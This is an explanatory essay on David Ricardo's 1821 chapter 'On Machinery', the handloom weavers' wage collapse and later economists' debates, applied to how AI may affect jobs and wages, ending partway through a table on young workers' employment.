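# Ricardo's "On Machinery" in the debate over AI, jobs and wages

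## What Ricardo argued in 1821

David Ricardo (1772–1823) was an English economist, a member of Parliament and one of the founders of modern economics. He published his main book, *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, in 1817, and added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition in 1821. In it he withdrew his earlier opinion that labour-saving machines benefit every class of society, and argued that they can make workers poorer while the owners of capital lose nothing.

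Economists who write about artificial intelligence cite the chapter because they face a similar question, which is whether pay will rise if AI raises output per worker. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, draw on Ricardo to argue that higher productivity did not automatically raise wages in his time and does not now. People who are less worried can also find support in the chapter. Samuel Hollander (2019), in *Retrospectives*, notes that Ricardo seemed to take both sides of the argument, sometimes within this one chapter.

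### The view he gave up

In 1819 Ricardo told the House of Commons, in a line that Acemoglu and Johnson quote, that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labor". He later set out the reasoning behind that opinion in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. A machine makes a good cheaper to produce. The first person to use it earns unusual profits until competitors copy it and the price falls to the new cost. Landlords, capitalists and workers all gain as buyers. Workers' money wages stay the same but buy more, so in modern terms their real wages rise.

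The weak point is the claim that money wages stay the same. Ricardo had defended it with an example about stockings. Suppose a machine lets the same workers make four times as many stockings, but demand only doubles. Some stocking makers lose their jobs. But the capital that used to pay them still exists, and its owner wants a profit from it, so he hires them to make something else. Following Adam Smith, Ricardo thought there would always be something else to make, because people can eat only so much but their desire for houses, clothes and furniture has no clear limit. Economists call this kind of reasoning the compensation argument, which holds that lower prices, new investment or new kinds of work make up for the jobs a machine removes.

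Ricardo wrote in 1821 that he was not aware of having published anything on machinery that he needed to retract, but he had forgotten a sentence in his earlier *Essay on Profits*. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, point to his statement there that improved machinery has "a decided tendency to raise the real wages of labour".

Ricardo still believed that machinery benefits landlords and capitalists, but no longer that it always benefits labourers. He said he had wrongly assumed that when a country's net income rises, its gross income must rise too. Gross income is the country's whole output, including the part that feeds and clothes the workers. Net income is what remains for capitalists and landlords as profit and rent. Owners decide whether to install a machine based on net income, but in Ricardo's account the number of workers the country can employ depends on gross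 income. A machine can therefore be profitable for its owner and still shrink the fund that supports workers.

### The £20,000 example

Ricardo argued from the example of a capitalist who farms and manufactures necessaries with a capital of £20,000. Of this, £7,000 is fixed capital, made up of buildings, tools and equipment. The other £13,000 is circulating capital, the food and necessaries he uses to pay wages. Over the year the workers produce necessaries worth £15,000. That replaces the £13,000 and leaves him £2,000 to consume, a profit of 10 per cent on his whole capital.

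The next year the capitalist puts half his men to building a machine, which is worth £7,500. The other half go on producing necessaries, but only half as much as before, also worth £7,500. Nobody has lost anything yet, because he has paid £13,000 in wages as usual, and his machine, necessaries and old fixed capital are together worth £22,000, which is his original capital plus the usual profit.

At the start of the third year, the capitalist takes his £2,000 profit out of the £7,500 of necessaries, which leaves only £5,500 to pay wages. The smaller workforce, helped by the machine, then has to produce just £7,500 a year to replace that £5,500 and yield the same £2,000 profit.

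| | Before | Year of building | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capital in use | £7,000 | £7,000 | £14,500 |
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Output | £15,000 | £7,500 of necessaries and a £7,500 machine | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Wages as a part of output | 87% | 87% | 73% |

The capitalist's profit is unchanged, but the fund for wages has fallen by 58 per cent, and the workers whom the missing £7,500 used to support have become, in Ricardo's word, "redundant". Ricardo asked why the capitalist should care whether the gross income is £3,000, £10,000 or £15,000, as long as his own income does not fall. He concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often harms them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

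The last line of the table gives what economists now call the labour share, the fraction of total income paid to workers. It is easily confused with the wage bill, which is the total amount paid. Both fall here, but the wage bill falls much further, mostly because output falls. Had workers kept 87 per cent of the smaller output, their wages would still have halved, to £6,500. The fall in their share reduces wages by only another £1,000. The wage bill can also rise while the labour share falls. If the machine had raised output to about £17,700, a labour share of 73 per cent would have paid the full £13,000, and any higher output at that share would have paid workers as a group more than before. A falling labour share therefore does not establish that wages are falling. The wage bill alone does not determine a single worker's real wage either, because that also depends on prices and on how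 many people divide the total.

### What the example needs

The Scottish economist John Ramsay McCulloch, a devoted follower of Ricardo, protested as soon as he read the chapter. Their letters appear in volume VIII of *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo* (1951) and show assumptions that Ricardo had left unstated. McCulloch argued that nobody installs a machine unless it makes goods cheaper, and that cheaper goods benefit everyone. He also complained that Ricardo had never said how long the machine would last.

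Ricardo accepted the complaint. He agreed that a machine that wears out in one year could not reduce the demand for labour, because its output must cover its full cost in that year, leaving the owner with as much to spend on wages as before. A machine that lasts ten years can recover its cost with a much smaller yearly output. In his new example, a manufacturer makes 10,000 yards of cloth at £2 a yard, spends 9,000 of them on labour and keeps 1,000, worth £2,000. With machinery and the same total capital, he makes only 3,000 yards but keeps 1,500. Even if the price drops to £1 10s, he earns £2,250. Cloth is then cheaper and the owner is richer, but the country has less cloth and fewer people work at making it.

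Freni and Salvadori rebuilt Ricardo's examples in the terms of modern production theory to find the conditions under which his exact numbers work. The economy must be stationary, with profits so low, at 10 per cent, that nobody saves and capital does not grow. The rate of profit must also stay the same after the machine is introduced. This holds if the machine is useful only on some of the better land, because in Ricardo's system the worst land in use determines the rate of profit throughout the economy. The capitalist installs the machine expecting an extra gain, but the gain then goes to landlords as higher rent.

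These are strong conditions, and Ricardo's companion example of a clothier needs a stranger one. His figures hold exactly only if the new method of making cloth is no more profitable than the old, yet a better method would normally raise profits throughout the economy because workers wear cloth. Freni and Salvadori do not think this invalidates the argument, because the assumptions isolate the effect so that a reader can see it. They stress that an example can prove only that something may happen, not that it must. They also say that in a growing economy new investment absorbs the displaced workers, leaving a temporary slowdown and some passing unemployment.

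Saving also matters because the harm in Ricardo's main example comes from how the capitalist pays for the machine, by converting a stock of wages into equipment. The harm depends very little on what the machine can do. According to *The Machinery Question*, an encyclopedia entry on the dispute, Ricardo's argument would hold even if the new machines were identical to those already in use, provided that their owners built them without additional saving.

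### Men and horses

Near the end of his discussion Ricardo added a different kind of case. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that the food supporting fifty of them could support horses instead, and that the horses would give him a larger crop, even after allowing for interest on the cost of buying them. The switch would profit him, but it would "not be for the interest of the men" unless his income grew enough for him to employ them as well as the horses.

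Ricardo noted that when horses replace workers, the country's net revenue, and even its gross revenue, may rise while the demand for labour falls. This fits poorly with what he had just written, that the power of employing labour always depends on the gross produce. The two can move in opposite directions because part of the larger output now goes to maintaining the horses instead of workers.

The horse case is closer to AI than the main example is. In the main example output falls by half, whereas the usual worry about AI is that output will grow and the demand for human work will not grow with it. A horse also directly replaces a man at his own job, unlike the machine in the main example, and the employer compares its running cost with a wage. The displaced men then need other work, which Ricardo thought they might find. They could not return to the farm, but a larger crop might support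 them in manufacturing or as servants.

### Why Ricardo still favoured machines

Ricardo hoped that nobody would conclude from all this that a country should discourage machinery, and he gave several reasons.

Ricardo explained that he had supposed a sudden invention only to make the principle clear. He said real inventions come gradually, and that they mostly influence where people invest newly saved capital and seldom divert existing capital from paying wages. Employers also don't adopt some machines until labour becomes expensive. He thought this was why employers were less tempted to use machinery in America, where food was easy to produce, than in England, where food was expensive and wages had to cover it.

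The machine also creates income. Cheaper goods let a capitalist live as well as before and save more, and when he invests the savings he hires workers. Ricardo expected this yearly saving soon to build a fund larger than the gross revenue the machine had originally destroyed. If the machine is productive enough that the gross produce never falls, every class gains. Ricardo added, however, that as capital grows, a rising share of it goes into machinery, so the demand for labour still grows, but more slowly than capital.

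Employment also depends on how the rich spend their money. A landlord who keeps many servants employs more people than one who buys carriages and fine furniture, so Ricardo thought workers had good reason to prefer the first. Freni and Salvadori calculate what happens in a related case, where landlords spend the extra rent from the machine on a luxury good. If workers make the luxury by hand, total employment recovers once the extra rent reaches £8,250 a year, in an economy whose original output was £15,000. If making it takes the same mixture of equipment and labour as farming does, recovery is certain only above £165,000. Spending by those who gain from the machine can therefore make up for the lost jobs, but only if their gains are very large or they buy things that take a great deal of labour to make.

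Ricardo firmly opposed discouraging the use of machinery. He argued that a state that did so would drive capital abroad, where it could earn more, and lose all the demand for labour which that capital had supported at home. Capital invested in machines at home would still employ some people, because "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men" and building it also takes labour. A country that discouraged machinery would also trade at a disadvantage, exchanging goods that took two days' labour to make for foreign goods that took one.

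Much of the reassurance depends on that clause. New savings raise the demand for labour only if the things people buy with them need workers to make or run them. Keeping capital at home protects wages only on the same condition. Steam engines in 1821 plainly did need such workers, and Ricardo did not argue the point.

### The letter to McCulloch

Ricardo once considered what would follow if the clause were false, in a letter rather than in the chapter. McCulloch had written back to him on 21 June 1821 with an extreme case: a manufacturer whose workers made 100,000 yards of cotton, of which 10,000 were profit, replaces them with a machine that lasts for ever and makes only the 10,000. McCulloch argued that so large a drop in production would surely raise the price of cotton, which a machine never does. Ricardo replied on 30 June that the price might rise a little for a time, but that much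 of the demand for corn and cloth had come from the workers' wages and would disappear when the wages did. He added that "if machinery could do all the work that labour now does ..."

This has become one of his best-known sentences in the debate over AI, and it is often attributed to the wrong source. *History Already Tells Us the Future of AI*, a newspaper article by Acemoglu and Johnson, places it in the chapter "On Machinery", but it does not appear there. In that chapter, Ricardo's case for leaving machinery alone depends on nearly the opposite premise, that machines always need men. A reader who thinks the sentence comes from the chapter will believe that he considered machines doing everything and still recommended them, when the machines he recommended were ones that create work for some people.

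The quotation also usually omits the next sentence of the letter, in which Ricardo wrote that nobody would be "entitled to consume any thing who was not a capitalist", with the means to buy or hire a machine. This shifts the subject from employment to ownership, because once nobody buys labour, a person's income depends on what they own.

Twelve days earlier Ricardo had sounded much more optimistic, telling McCulloch that if God gave us ready-made steam engines that could work without human labour, the gift would injure no class. He did not try to reconcile the two remarks, but they may concern different dangers. An engine that costs nothing takes nothing out of the fund for wages, so the mechanism in the £20,000 example does not apply. The later letter describes a danger that remains even if machines are free to build, as long as some people own them and others do not.

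### Wicksell's objection and Samuelson's defence

The main theoretical attack on the chapter came from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, early in the twentieth century. Wicksell thought Ricardo had ended his analysis too soon. Dismissed workers would compete for jobs and push wages down, and at the lower wage it would become worth expanding the old labour-intensive methods again, which would eventually put the workers back in jobs.

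He illustrated this with ten equal estates. Each employs 100 labourers at 500 shillings a year and produces 100,000 shillings' worth of goods. One owner adopts a method that needs only 50 men and yields 77,500 shillings. His output falls, but his surplus after wages rises from 50,000 to 52,500 shillings. The 50 dismissed men look for work, and the wage drops to 450 shillings. At that wage, each of the other nine estates takes on five more men, and the first estate takes back five. All 1,000 men have jobs again. Total output is 1,001,500 shillings, slightly more than the original million, so the fall in gross produce that Ricardo predicted has not happened. But every worker earns a tenth less, and the labour share has fallen from 50 per cent to about 45.

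Humphrey (2004), in *Ricardo versus Wicksell on Job Losses and Technological Change*, presents Wicksell's argument as a reversal of Ricardo's, with technical progress raising output and preserving jobs. That is a fair account of output and employment. But Wicksell was hardly more optimistic than Ricardo about wages, so Humphrey's summary says that innovation benefits everyone if profit-sharing schemes supplement it.

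The American economist Paul Samuelson defended Ricardo in two papers, *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery* (1988) and *Ricardo Was Right!* (1989). In the first, he argued that Wicksell had overlooked an assumption built into the whole of Ricardo's system, that population adjusts until wages are just enough to live on. If the subsistence wage in Wicksell's example is 500 shillings, a wage of 450 cannot last. The number of workers then falls over time until scarcity brings the wage back to 500. The smaller workforce produces less, so the gross produce falls after all, while rent and interest together end up higher. Markets clear throughout, and nobody makes an error or refuses a job. Wicksell had seen that wages might drop below subsistence, and had pointed out that poor relief could make up the difference, as it had in England.

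Samuelson (1994), in *The Classical Classical Fallacy*, defended Ricardo's conclusion but rejected much of his reasoning. He called it a fallacy to think that fixed capital is bad for wages and circulating capital good for them, a contrast on which Ricardo's £20,000 example depends. He reached Ricardo's result without any capital. In his example, corn is the only good, grown with labour and land in fixed proportions, and someone finds a way to grow the same corn with fewer workers. There are then too many workers for the land, and competition among them can drive the wage towards zero until their numbers shrink. A different machine might replace land instead and make labour more valuable. The effect on wages depends on which factor of production an invention replaces, and no law of economics guarantees that it will not be labour. Samuelson also thought Ricardo's reassurances about savings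 and servants sounded like wishful thinking, though he noted that real wages had risen with technical change since 1750.

The subsistence assumption is the hardest part of this defence to maintain for a modern economy, because few economists now expect a fall in wages to reduce the population until pay recovers. Without that assumption, Wicksell is right about output, and workers lose through lower pay rather than a fall in their numbers. Wicksell concluded that the remedy was to change how society divides its income, because keeping out the better method would only leave less to divide.

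## The handloom weavers and what history shows

The fullest use of Ricardo in the debate over AI is *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, a study of the British cotton trade. Acemoglu and Johnson follow the handloom weavers through two waves of machinery. Mechanised spinning made the weavers prosperous, but their pay collapsed when weaving itself was mechanised.

### Two machines in one industry

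Spinners turn raw cotton into yarn, and weavers turn the yarn into cloth. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut that to 2,000 hours in 1780, a larger mule cut it to 1,000 around 1790, and by about 1795 power-assisted mules needed 300.

Some hand spinners lost their work, and there were riots against the spinning machines in 1779. But the cheap yarn still needed weaving, and weavers worked by hand, mostly at home. The trade was easy to learn and cost little to enter, so many former spinners took it up. By later accounts, a weaver in the good years from about 1780 to 1800 could earn 40 shillings in a four-day week. Cotton's share of British national income grew from about 1 per cent in the early 1780s to 7 or 8 per cent by 1811–13.

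Factories began to adopt the power loom on some scale in the 1810s, and it took over the weavers' own task. This time the weavers could not move into a neighbouring trade, because machines already did much of the spinning. Acemoglu and Johnson find little sign of gains elsewhere either. Coal miners earned about the same money wage in 1822 as in 1800, and families spent too little of their budgets on clothing for cheaper cloth to free much money for other purchases.

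### The fall in weavers' pay

Most of the figures come from the wage and employment series for the cotton industry that George Henry Wood published in 1910. Wages are weekly and in old pence (240 to the pound).

| | 1806 | 1813 | 1820 | Early 1830s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power looms | few | 2,400 | 14,150 | 100,000 (1833) |
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 212,000 | 240,000 | 213,000 (1833) |
| Handloom weaver's wage | 240d | – | 99d | 75d (1830) |
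| Factory worker's wage | 121d | – | 124d | – |

Consumer prices rose by about 10 per cent between the early 1800s and the early to mid-1820s. The weavers' real wages fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820, to about a quarter of their level in the good years. In 1806 a weaver earned twice as much as a factory worker, but by 1820 he earned a fifth less.

A parliamentary committee of 1835 measured the fall in weavers' earnings by averaging the quantities of flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat that a week's earnings could buy. The average fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–25. This index is crude, since potatoes dominate it, but it is consistent with the wage series.

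The wage series has its own weaknesses. Employers paid weavers by the piece, and output varied greatly from one weaver to another, so a typical weaver's earnings are uncertain. Weavers also seem to have worked longer as rates fell, up to 14 or 16 hours a day by the 1830s, so weekly earnings understate the fall in hourly pay. Parliament was investigating in response to weavers' petitions, so the weavers had a reason to exaggerate. However, the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond found the same decline in accounts by people with no sympathy for the weavers.

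The cause of the decline is less certain than its size. In 1813 there was one power loom for every 88 handloom weavers. A power loom worked hardly faster than a man in the first decade of the century, and at most seven and a half times as fast by the mid-1820s. Even at the later speed, the looms of 1813 would have replaced only 18,000 weavers and those of 1820 about 106,000. Yet the piece rate for muslin at Bolton was falling soon after 1800, and near Colne, in Lancashire, a weaving family's weekly earnings fell from 52 shillings in 1814 to 27 in 1816.

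Other changes could also have lowered the weavers' pay in those years. Almost anyone could enter the trade, and the number of weavers grew by 30 per cent between 1806 and 1820. The long war with France ended in 1815, which would have sent many soldiers back to the labour market. Ishii (2018), in *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery*, reports that McCulloch thought the wartime army had kept wages up by taking men out of that market. The power loom is therefore a better explanation for why the weavers' pay never recovered than for why it first fell. *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), a summary from the two economists' own centre, the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, nevertheless attributes the whole collapse to the spread of the loom between 1800 and 1820.

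The weavers were slow to leave handloom weaving. The historian David Landes attributed this to stubborn independence, since a man working at home chose his own hours and a factory hand did not. But the factories had few jobs. They employed only 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, and they preferred women and children, who cost less. Large numbers of handloom weavers left the trade only in the 1830s and 1840s, and by 1850 just 40,000 remained.

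### Why pay can fall as productivity rises

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that many economists confuse average with marginal productivity when they expect wages to follow productivity. Average productivity is total output divided by the number of workers. Marginal productivity is the output one more worker would add, which is what matters to an employer deciding whether to hire.

Suppose ten people each weave 10 yards of cloth a day, and an eleventh would add another 10. The owner then buys a machine that weaves 200 yards a day with two people to mind it. Output per worker rises from 10 yards to 100, but a third minder would add nothing. Someone still working a handloom elsewhere makes 10 yards a day as before, but that work is now worth less because the cloth has to sell at the lower price of machine-made cloth.

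The two measures do rise together under some conditions. If doubling both machines and workers doubles output, and owners can keep buying machines at the same cost, they will keep adding machines and hiring workers to run them until workers become scarce and wages rise. So whether automation lowers pay depends partly on how easily the stock of capital can grow.

When a machine takes over a task that workers did, the direct effect is a fall in demand for labour, which Acemoglu and Johnson call displacement. Growth can outweigh this effect if customers buy so much more of the cheaper product that the industry needs extra people for the tasks it has not automated, or if a related trade expands, as weaving did after 1780. Even then, the workers' share of the industry's income tends to fall, because a larger share goes to the owners of the machines.

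In their account, new tasks are a more powerful remedy. These are kinds of work that did not exist before and in which people are more productive than machines, and they raise both wages and the labour share. Railways and heavy industry began creating such work only in the 1830s, and it became widespread only after about 1850.

They take the last part of the framework from the historian E. P. Thompson, whose book *The Making of the English Working Class* described what workers lost to the factory besides income. Weavers had worked as families, at their own pace, and sold cloth to merchants. In the factory, an employer set their hours and watched them. Workers could not legally bargain as a group, and fewer than one man in ten had the vote before 1832, while factory owners reportedly agreed not to hire anyone who had quit a neighbouring mill. So even where machines made workers more valuable,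 those workers had little means of claiming a share of the gains. The best evidence for this comes from factory workers, whom the technology favoured but whose real wages rose little from around 1820 until about 1850.

Acemoglu and Johnson apply the same reasoning to AI. They think the results for workers could be as bad as those of the early factories, or worse, if firms use it mainly to automate existing work and monitor staff. Workers are more likely to gain, in their view, if firms use it to give people better information for solving problems, and so create new tasks. They regard the direction AI takes as a choice that depends on incentives and on who has power.

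### What changed Ricardo's mind

Acemoglu and Johnson also think the weavers help to explain why Ricardo wrote his chapter. In his earlier years he had seen displaced spinners find work at the loom, which fitted his optimism. From 1819, while weavers were protesting about their pay, he sat in Parliament and on its committee on the Poor Laws, the system of relief for the destitute. In August 1819 the authorities forcibly broke up a reform meeting of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester, an event soon known as Peterloo. Acemoglu and Johnson call the influence of these events "likely" and admit that nobody has found a decisive moment. The later summary from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative presents it as fact.

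The documents give the weavers little support. Ricardo gave the Commons his assurance about machinery in December 1819, four months after Peterloo, when most of the fall in weavers' pay had already happened. According to Edwin Cannan's summary of the speech in *Ricardo in Parliament* (1894), Ricardo blamed the distress on low profits, which drove capital abroad, and on the corn laws, which kept grain expensive by restricting imports.

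The Italian economist Piero Sraffa, who edited Ricardo's works, used Ricardo's letters and notes to trace his change of mind in an introduction available as Liberty Fund's *Editor's Intro to Principles of Political Economy*. Sraffa's account begins with John Barton, who argued in an 1817 pamphlet that the demand for labour depends on circulating capital, not fixed capital. Barton also wrote to Ricardo, who rejected the argument. Acemoglu and Johnson see this rejection as a reason to think that events, not Barton, later persuaded him.

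But Ricardo met Barton's argument again, twice, in 1820. In January McCulloch reviewed the pamphlet and agreed that the first effect of a new machine is to lower wages. Ricardo replied in March that machinery "never diminishes the demand for labour". He reasoned, in a passage Ishii quotes, that if a machine made wages fall, the next employer would find workers cheaper than another machine. Wicksell later raised a similar argument against him. McCulloch was convinced, and by March 1821 he was arguing in print that no machine could reduce wages. By then Ricardo had adopted McCulloch's earlier view.

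Ricardo encountered Barton's argument for the second time in the autumn of 1820, while writing notes on a new book by his friend Thomas Malthus. Malthus quoted Barton but played down his point. Ricardo took Barton's side in his note, writing that if owners put their capital into machinery "there will be little demand for an increased quantity of labour". Another note contains an early version of his example of horses replacing men. An acquaintance named Mallet recorded that he had raised an objection over dinner at Ricardo's house, and that Ricardo later told him it had led to the new chapter. Ricardo had apparently not changed his view by 29 November 1820, but Malthus knew of the change by 12 March 1821.

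That leaves a gap of less than four months, after a season in which Ricardo argued with other economists in writing. He credited "further reflection", and the chapter quotes Barton with approval. Nothing in this record connects his change of mind to the power loom, though the weavers' troubles may have mattered indirectly, since the distress of the poor was why Barton and McCulloch were writing about wages.

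Scholars also disagree about how pessimistic the chapter is. Joel Mokyr and two fellow economic historians take Ricardo to mean that higher productivity would eventually bring more saving and more demand for labour. Acemoglu and Johnson acknowledge this reading in a footnote, and Ricardo's passages on saving support it. In September 2026 the Brazilian economist Leo Monasterio, in the subtitle of *David Ricardo era um pessimista tecnológico?* ("Was David Ricardo a technological pessimist?"), accused Acemoglu and Johnson of forcing the point. The charge is fair when applied to their account of why Ricardo changed his mind, but their economic framework does not depend on that account.

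The cotton trade also fits Ricardo's £20,000 example badly, because cotton output soared instead of shrinking. The industry's total employment, including handloom weavers, also rose by about a third between 1806 and 1820, while its average money wage fell from 200 to 108 pence a week. McCulloch had correctly predicted that cheaper cotton would create more jobs, but he had not expected them to pay so much less.

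### Wages in the rest of the economy

The economic historian Robert Allen argues that other workers did not prosper either, which would make the weavers' experience matter more to the argument. He named the years from 1790 to 1840 "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of the English working class in 1845. By the estimates behind this view, output per head grew by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages grew by 12 per cent. The labour share fell from about 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1845. But between 1840 and 1900, real wages rose faster than output per worker.

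Gregory Clark disputes the pause, finding that real wages rose by 51 per cent between 1815 and 1851, against 25 per cent in Allen's series. Their figures for money wages hardly differ, and much of the gap comes from the price of bread. Clark estimates bread prices from wheat prices because he suspects that loaves got worse over time, while Allen uses recorded prices for a loaf whose quality the law defined. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen, with good reason, since he has direct evidence and Clark infers the decline in quality. Both series show real wages stagnating before 1815, and both show the weavers' collapse.

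Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf raise a different doubt. When they compare output with annual earnings, allowing for changes in the length of the working year, the pause largely disappears. That would mean family incomes did better than daily wages suggest, but people who earn more only by working more days have not had a rise in daily pay.

Even if the pause was real, machinery may not have caused it. Population was growing at an unprecedented rate, war and bad harvests raised the price of grain, and the corn laws then kept it high. Cotton was the only large industry in which factory machines had displaced large numbers of craftsmen, and it made up less than a tenth of the economy.

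The history of the handloom weavers disproves the claim that rising productivity must raise workers' pay in the industry where it happens, and it shows that the damage can outlast a working life. It does not show what AI will do to wages in general. It also suggests looking for damage in pay rather than in the number of workers, since a headcount in 1820 would have missed the weavers' decline by finding more of them than ever before.

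The comparison could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Today's workers can vote and join unions, and most rich countries support people who lose their jobs. But displaced spinners could take up weaving because nobody had yet mechanised it. If AI takes over tasks in many occupations at once, fewer people will have a related trade to move into.

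## Autor, Brynjolfsson and the evidence from today's labour market

David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, and Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, are two of the most influential economists writing about AI and work. Autor sets out his argument about AI in *Beyond Job Displacement*, written with Thompson, and Brynjolfsson sets out his in *The Turing Trap* (2022). Both essays address Ricardo's question of whether workers can lose from a technology that makes the economy more productive. Neither names Ricardo, and only *Beyond Job Displacement* mentions the handloom weavers.

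### Easy tasks and expert tasks

Forty years ago, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine record-keeping, and computers seemed likely to replace both. Software took over the accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic but left them with the difficult reconciliations. Their pay rose by 39 per cent and their numbers fell by 32 per cent. Scanners and stock-management systems took over the inventory clerks' tracking and pricing, which had needed training, and left them with counting and stocking. Their pay fell by 13 per cent and their numbers rose by 175 per cent.

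Autor and Neil Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks the machines took over. When machines do the easy part of a job, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. When machines do the expert part, more people can do the remaining work, and competition among them lowers pay. Autor and Thompson accept the usual view that automation reduces the work employers need done, which lowers pay and employment together. They add that it also changes who is able to do the job, and that this second effect moves pay and employment in opposite directions.

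They tested this on 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured each occupation's expertise by its task descriptions, counting a task as more expert if describing it takes rare, specialised vocabulary. Occupations one standard deviation higher on this measure paid 16 to 31 per cent more, even after allowing for education and broad type of occupation. When an occupation's expertise rose by one standard deviation over time, its pay rose by about 18 per cent, whether its number of tasks grew or shrank.

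Vocabulary is an indirect measure, since an easy task can have a technical name. The estimates also compare occupations, so they help predict which workers will do better than others but not whether wages as a whole will rise. Ricardo asked about wages as a whole, and he treated labourers as interchangeable. Autor and Thompson add a way for workers to lose that is not in his chapter, in which employers want more workers but pay them less.

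The weavers' trade also grew while its pay fell. Handloom weaving was easy to learn, so the weavers poorly fit Autor and Thompson's description of them as skilled artisans whose expertise the factories made worthless.

The framework predicts that AI will affect people in the same occupation differently. A senior software engineer hands routine coding to AI and spends more time on design, so their pay should rise. Writing working code was the expert part of a junior engineer's job, so Autor and Thompson expect AI to lower entry-level pay in software. They say it may also increase employment as people with less technical skill enter the field.

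They also expect new kinds of expertise to appear, since about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 were in specialities that did not exist in 1940. But the people who lose their jobs are usually not the ones who get the new work. Few factory workers who lost their jobs to automation became programmers.

### If labour stops being scarce

All of this assumes that machines leave some part of the job to people. Autor and Thompson also consider a future in which machines do the whole job. Beachfront land and social status would still be scarce, but labour would not, and most people would have nothing to sell. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs much like today's, but they are less sure about 2040 and 2050.

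Besides lost income, they worry that many people could lose the purpose work gives them, and that voters who contribute nothing to production might not keep their political influence for long. They think a democracy could reach a crisis well before machines do everything if labour's share of income fell steeply within a decade or two.

Their main proposal is universal basic capital, which would give every person a substantial ownership stake in productive assets from birth. They prefer this to a tax-funded basic income because a basic income needs continuing political support. In a letter to McCulloch, Ricardo imagined a world in which only capitalists could consume, and this scheme would make everyone a capitalist. But if governments gave stakes only to recent and future generations of children, ownership would take decades to spread. Most of the world's workers also live in countries that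 could not afford the scheme.

### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson focuses on what happens to workers' power before that point. His title refers to the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed testing whether people could distinguish a machine's answers from a human's. Brynjolfsson argues that researchers have pursued imitation ever since, and that it is the wrong goal. He contrasts automation, in which a machine does what people already do, with augmentation, in which it lets them do something they could not do before.

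Automation and augmentation both raise productivity, but they affect bargaining differently. Someone who controls an asset a firm needs can demand good pay and a say in decisions. For most workers that asset is their knowledge, which nobody can take from them. Once software contains the same knowledge, the software's owner can copy that knowledge, sell it and concentrate it in one place. Workers then lose economic power, and they tend to lose political power as a result. A government could share out the proceeds of a fully automated economy, but the recipients would have little power to object if the owners later changed the terms. In this condition, which Brynjolfsson calls the Turing Trap, people without power have no way to improve their position.

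Brynjolfsson agrees with Samuelson that "no economic law ensures everyone will share this growing pie". He is more hopeful about history, because he thinks augmentation has been more important than automation for most of the past 200 years. The market price of an hour's work has risen more than tenfold since 1820. He illustrates the limits of automation by imagining ancient Greeks with machines that did all their existing work. They would have had plenty of leisure and free clay pots, but no modern medicine.

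Brynjolfsson thinks firms and governments now favour automation too much. In 2021 the top US federal tax rate was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains, and a business without employees pays no payroll tax. He wants to remove such incentives, not to slow the technology down.

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have replied that automating one group's tasks can open work to another group. In the medical example in Autor and Thompson's essay, if AI can diagnose complex conditions, doctors may lose their monopoly on diagnosis and some of their pay. Nurse practitioners could then treat patients whom they now have to refer, and earn more. The same software automates the doctor's work and augments the nurse's, so an engineer cannot tell from the task alone which kind of AI they are building.

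This is a good objection to telling researchers not to imitate people. Brynjolfsson partly concedes it in a note. He says the distinction is harder to draw in practice than in theory, so he prefers broad tax and training incentives to rules about particular technologies. The objection is weaker against his argument about power. Nurses gain because patients still need a person to treat them. If AI could also do the nurse's work, automating diagnosis would open up no new work for anyone. Ricardo's case for machinery also depended on machines needing people.

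### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on AI's effects so far comes from a payroll study that Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues first published in August 2025. In the latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow full-time workers up to June 2026 at a fixed set of American firms that use the payroll company ADP. The sample has between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. The researchers rank occupations by how easily a language model could take over their tasks, divide them into five groups, and compare employment across the groups since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

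Total employment shows little sign of damage. It rose by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. Growth has since slowed. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly series from the same project, that in the year to July 2026 employment rose by 0.1 per cent in highly exposed occupations and 1.1 per cent in the least exposed.

The larger change is among workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier, the gap was 15 per cent. It arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Older workers show no comparable gap.

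The 19 per cent figure is relative, and almost half of the divergence behind it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. If AI opened those jobs to young people, as Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb suggest it can, the gap would widen even though some of the change was good for workers.

The study also partly tests Brynjolfsson's distinction, using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models in each occupation. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where users delegate whole tasks to the AI, by about 10 per cent for each standard deviation increase in such use. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly work with the AI, with the clearest gains among workers over 40.

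### How much of this is AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI, for reasons their own adjustments make clear. The next table compares 22-to-25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms in the data since 2018.

| Adjustment | Relative fall in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
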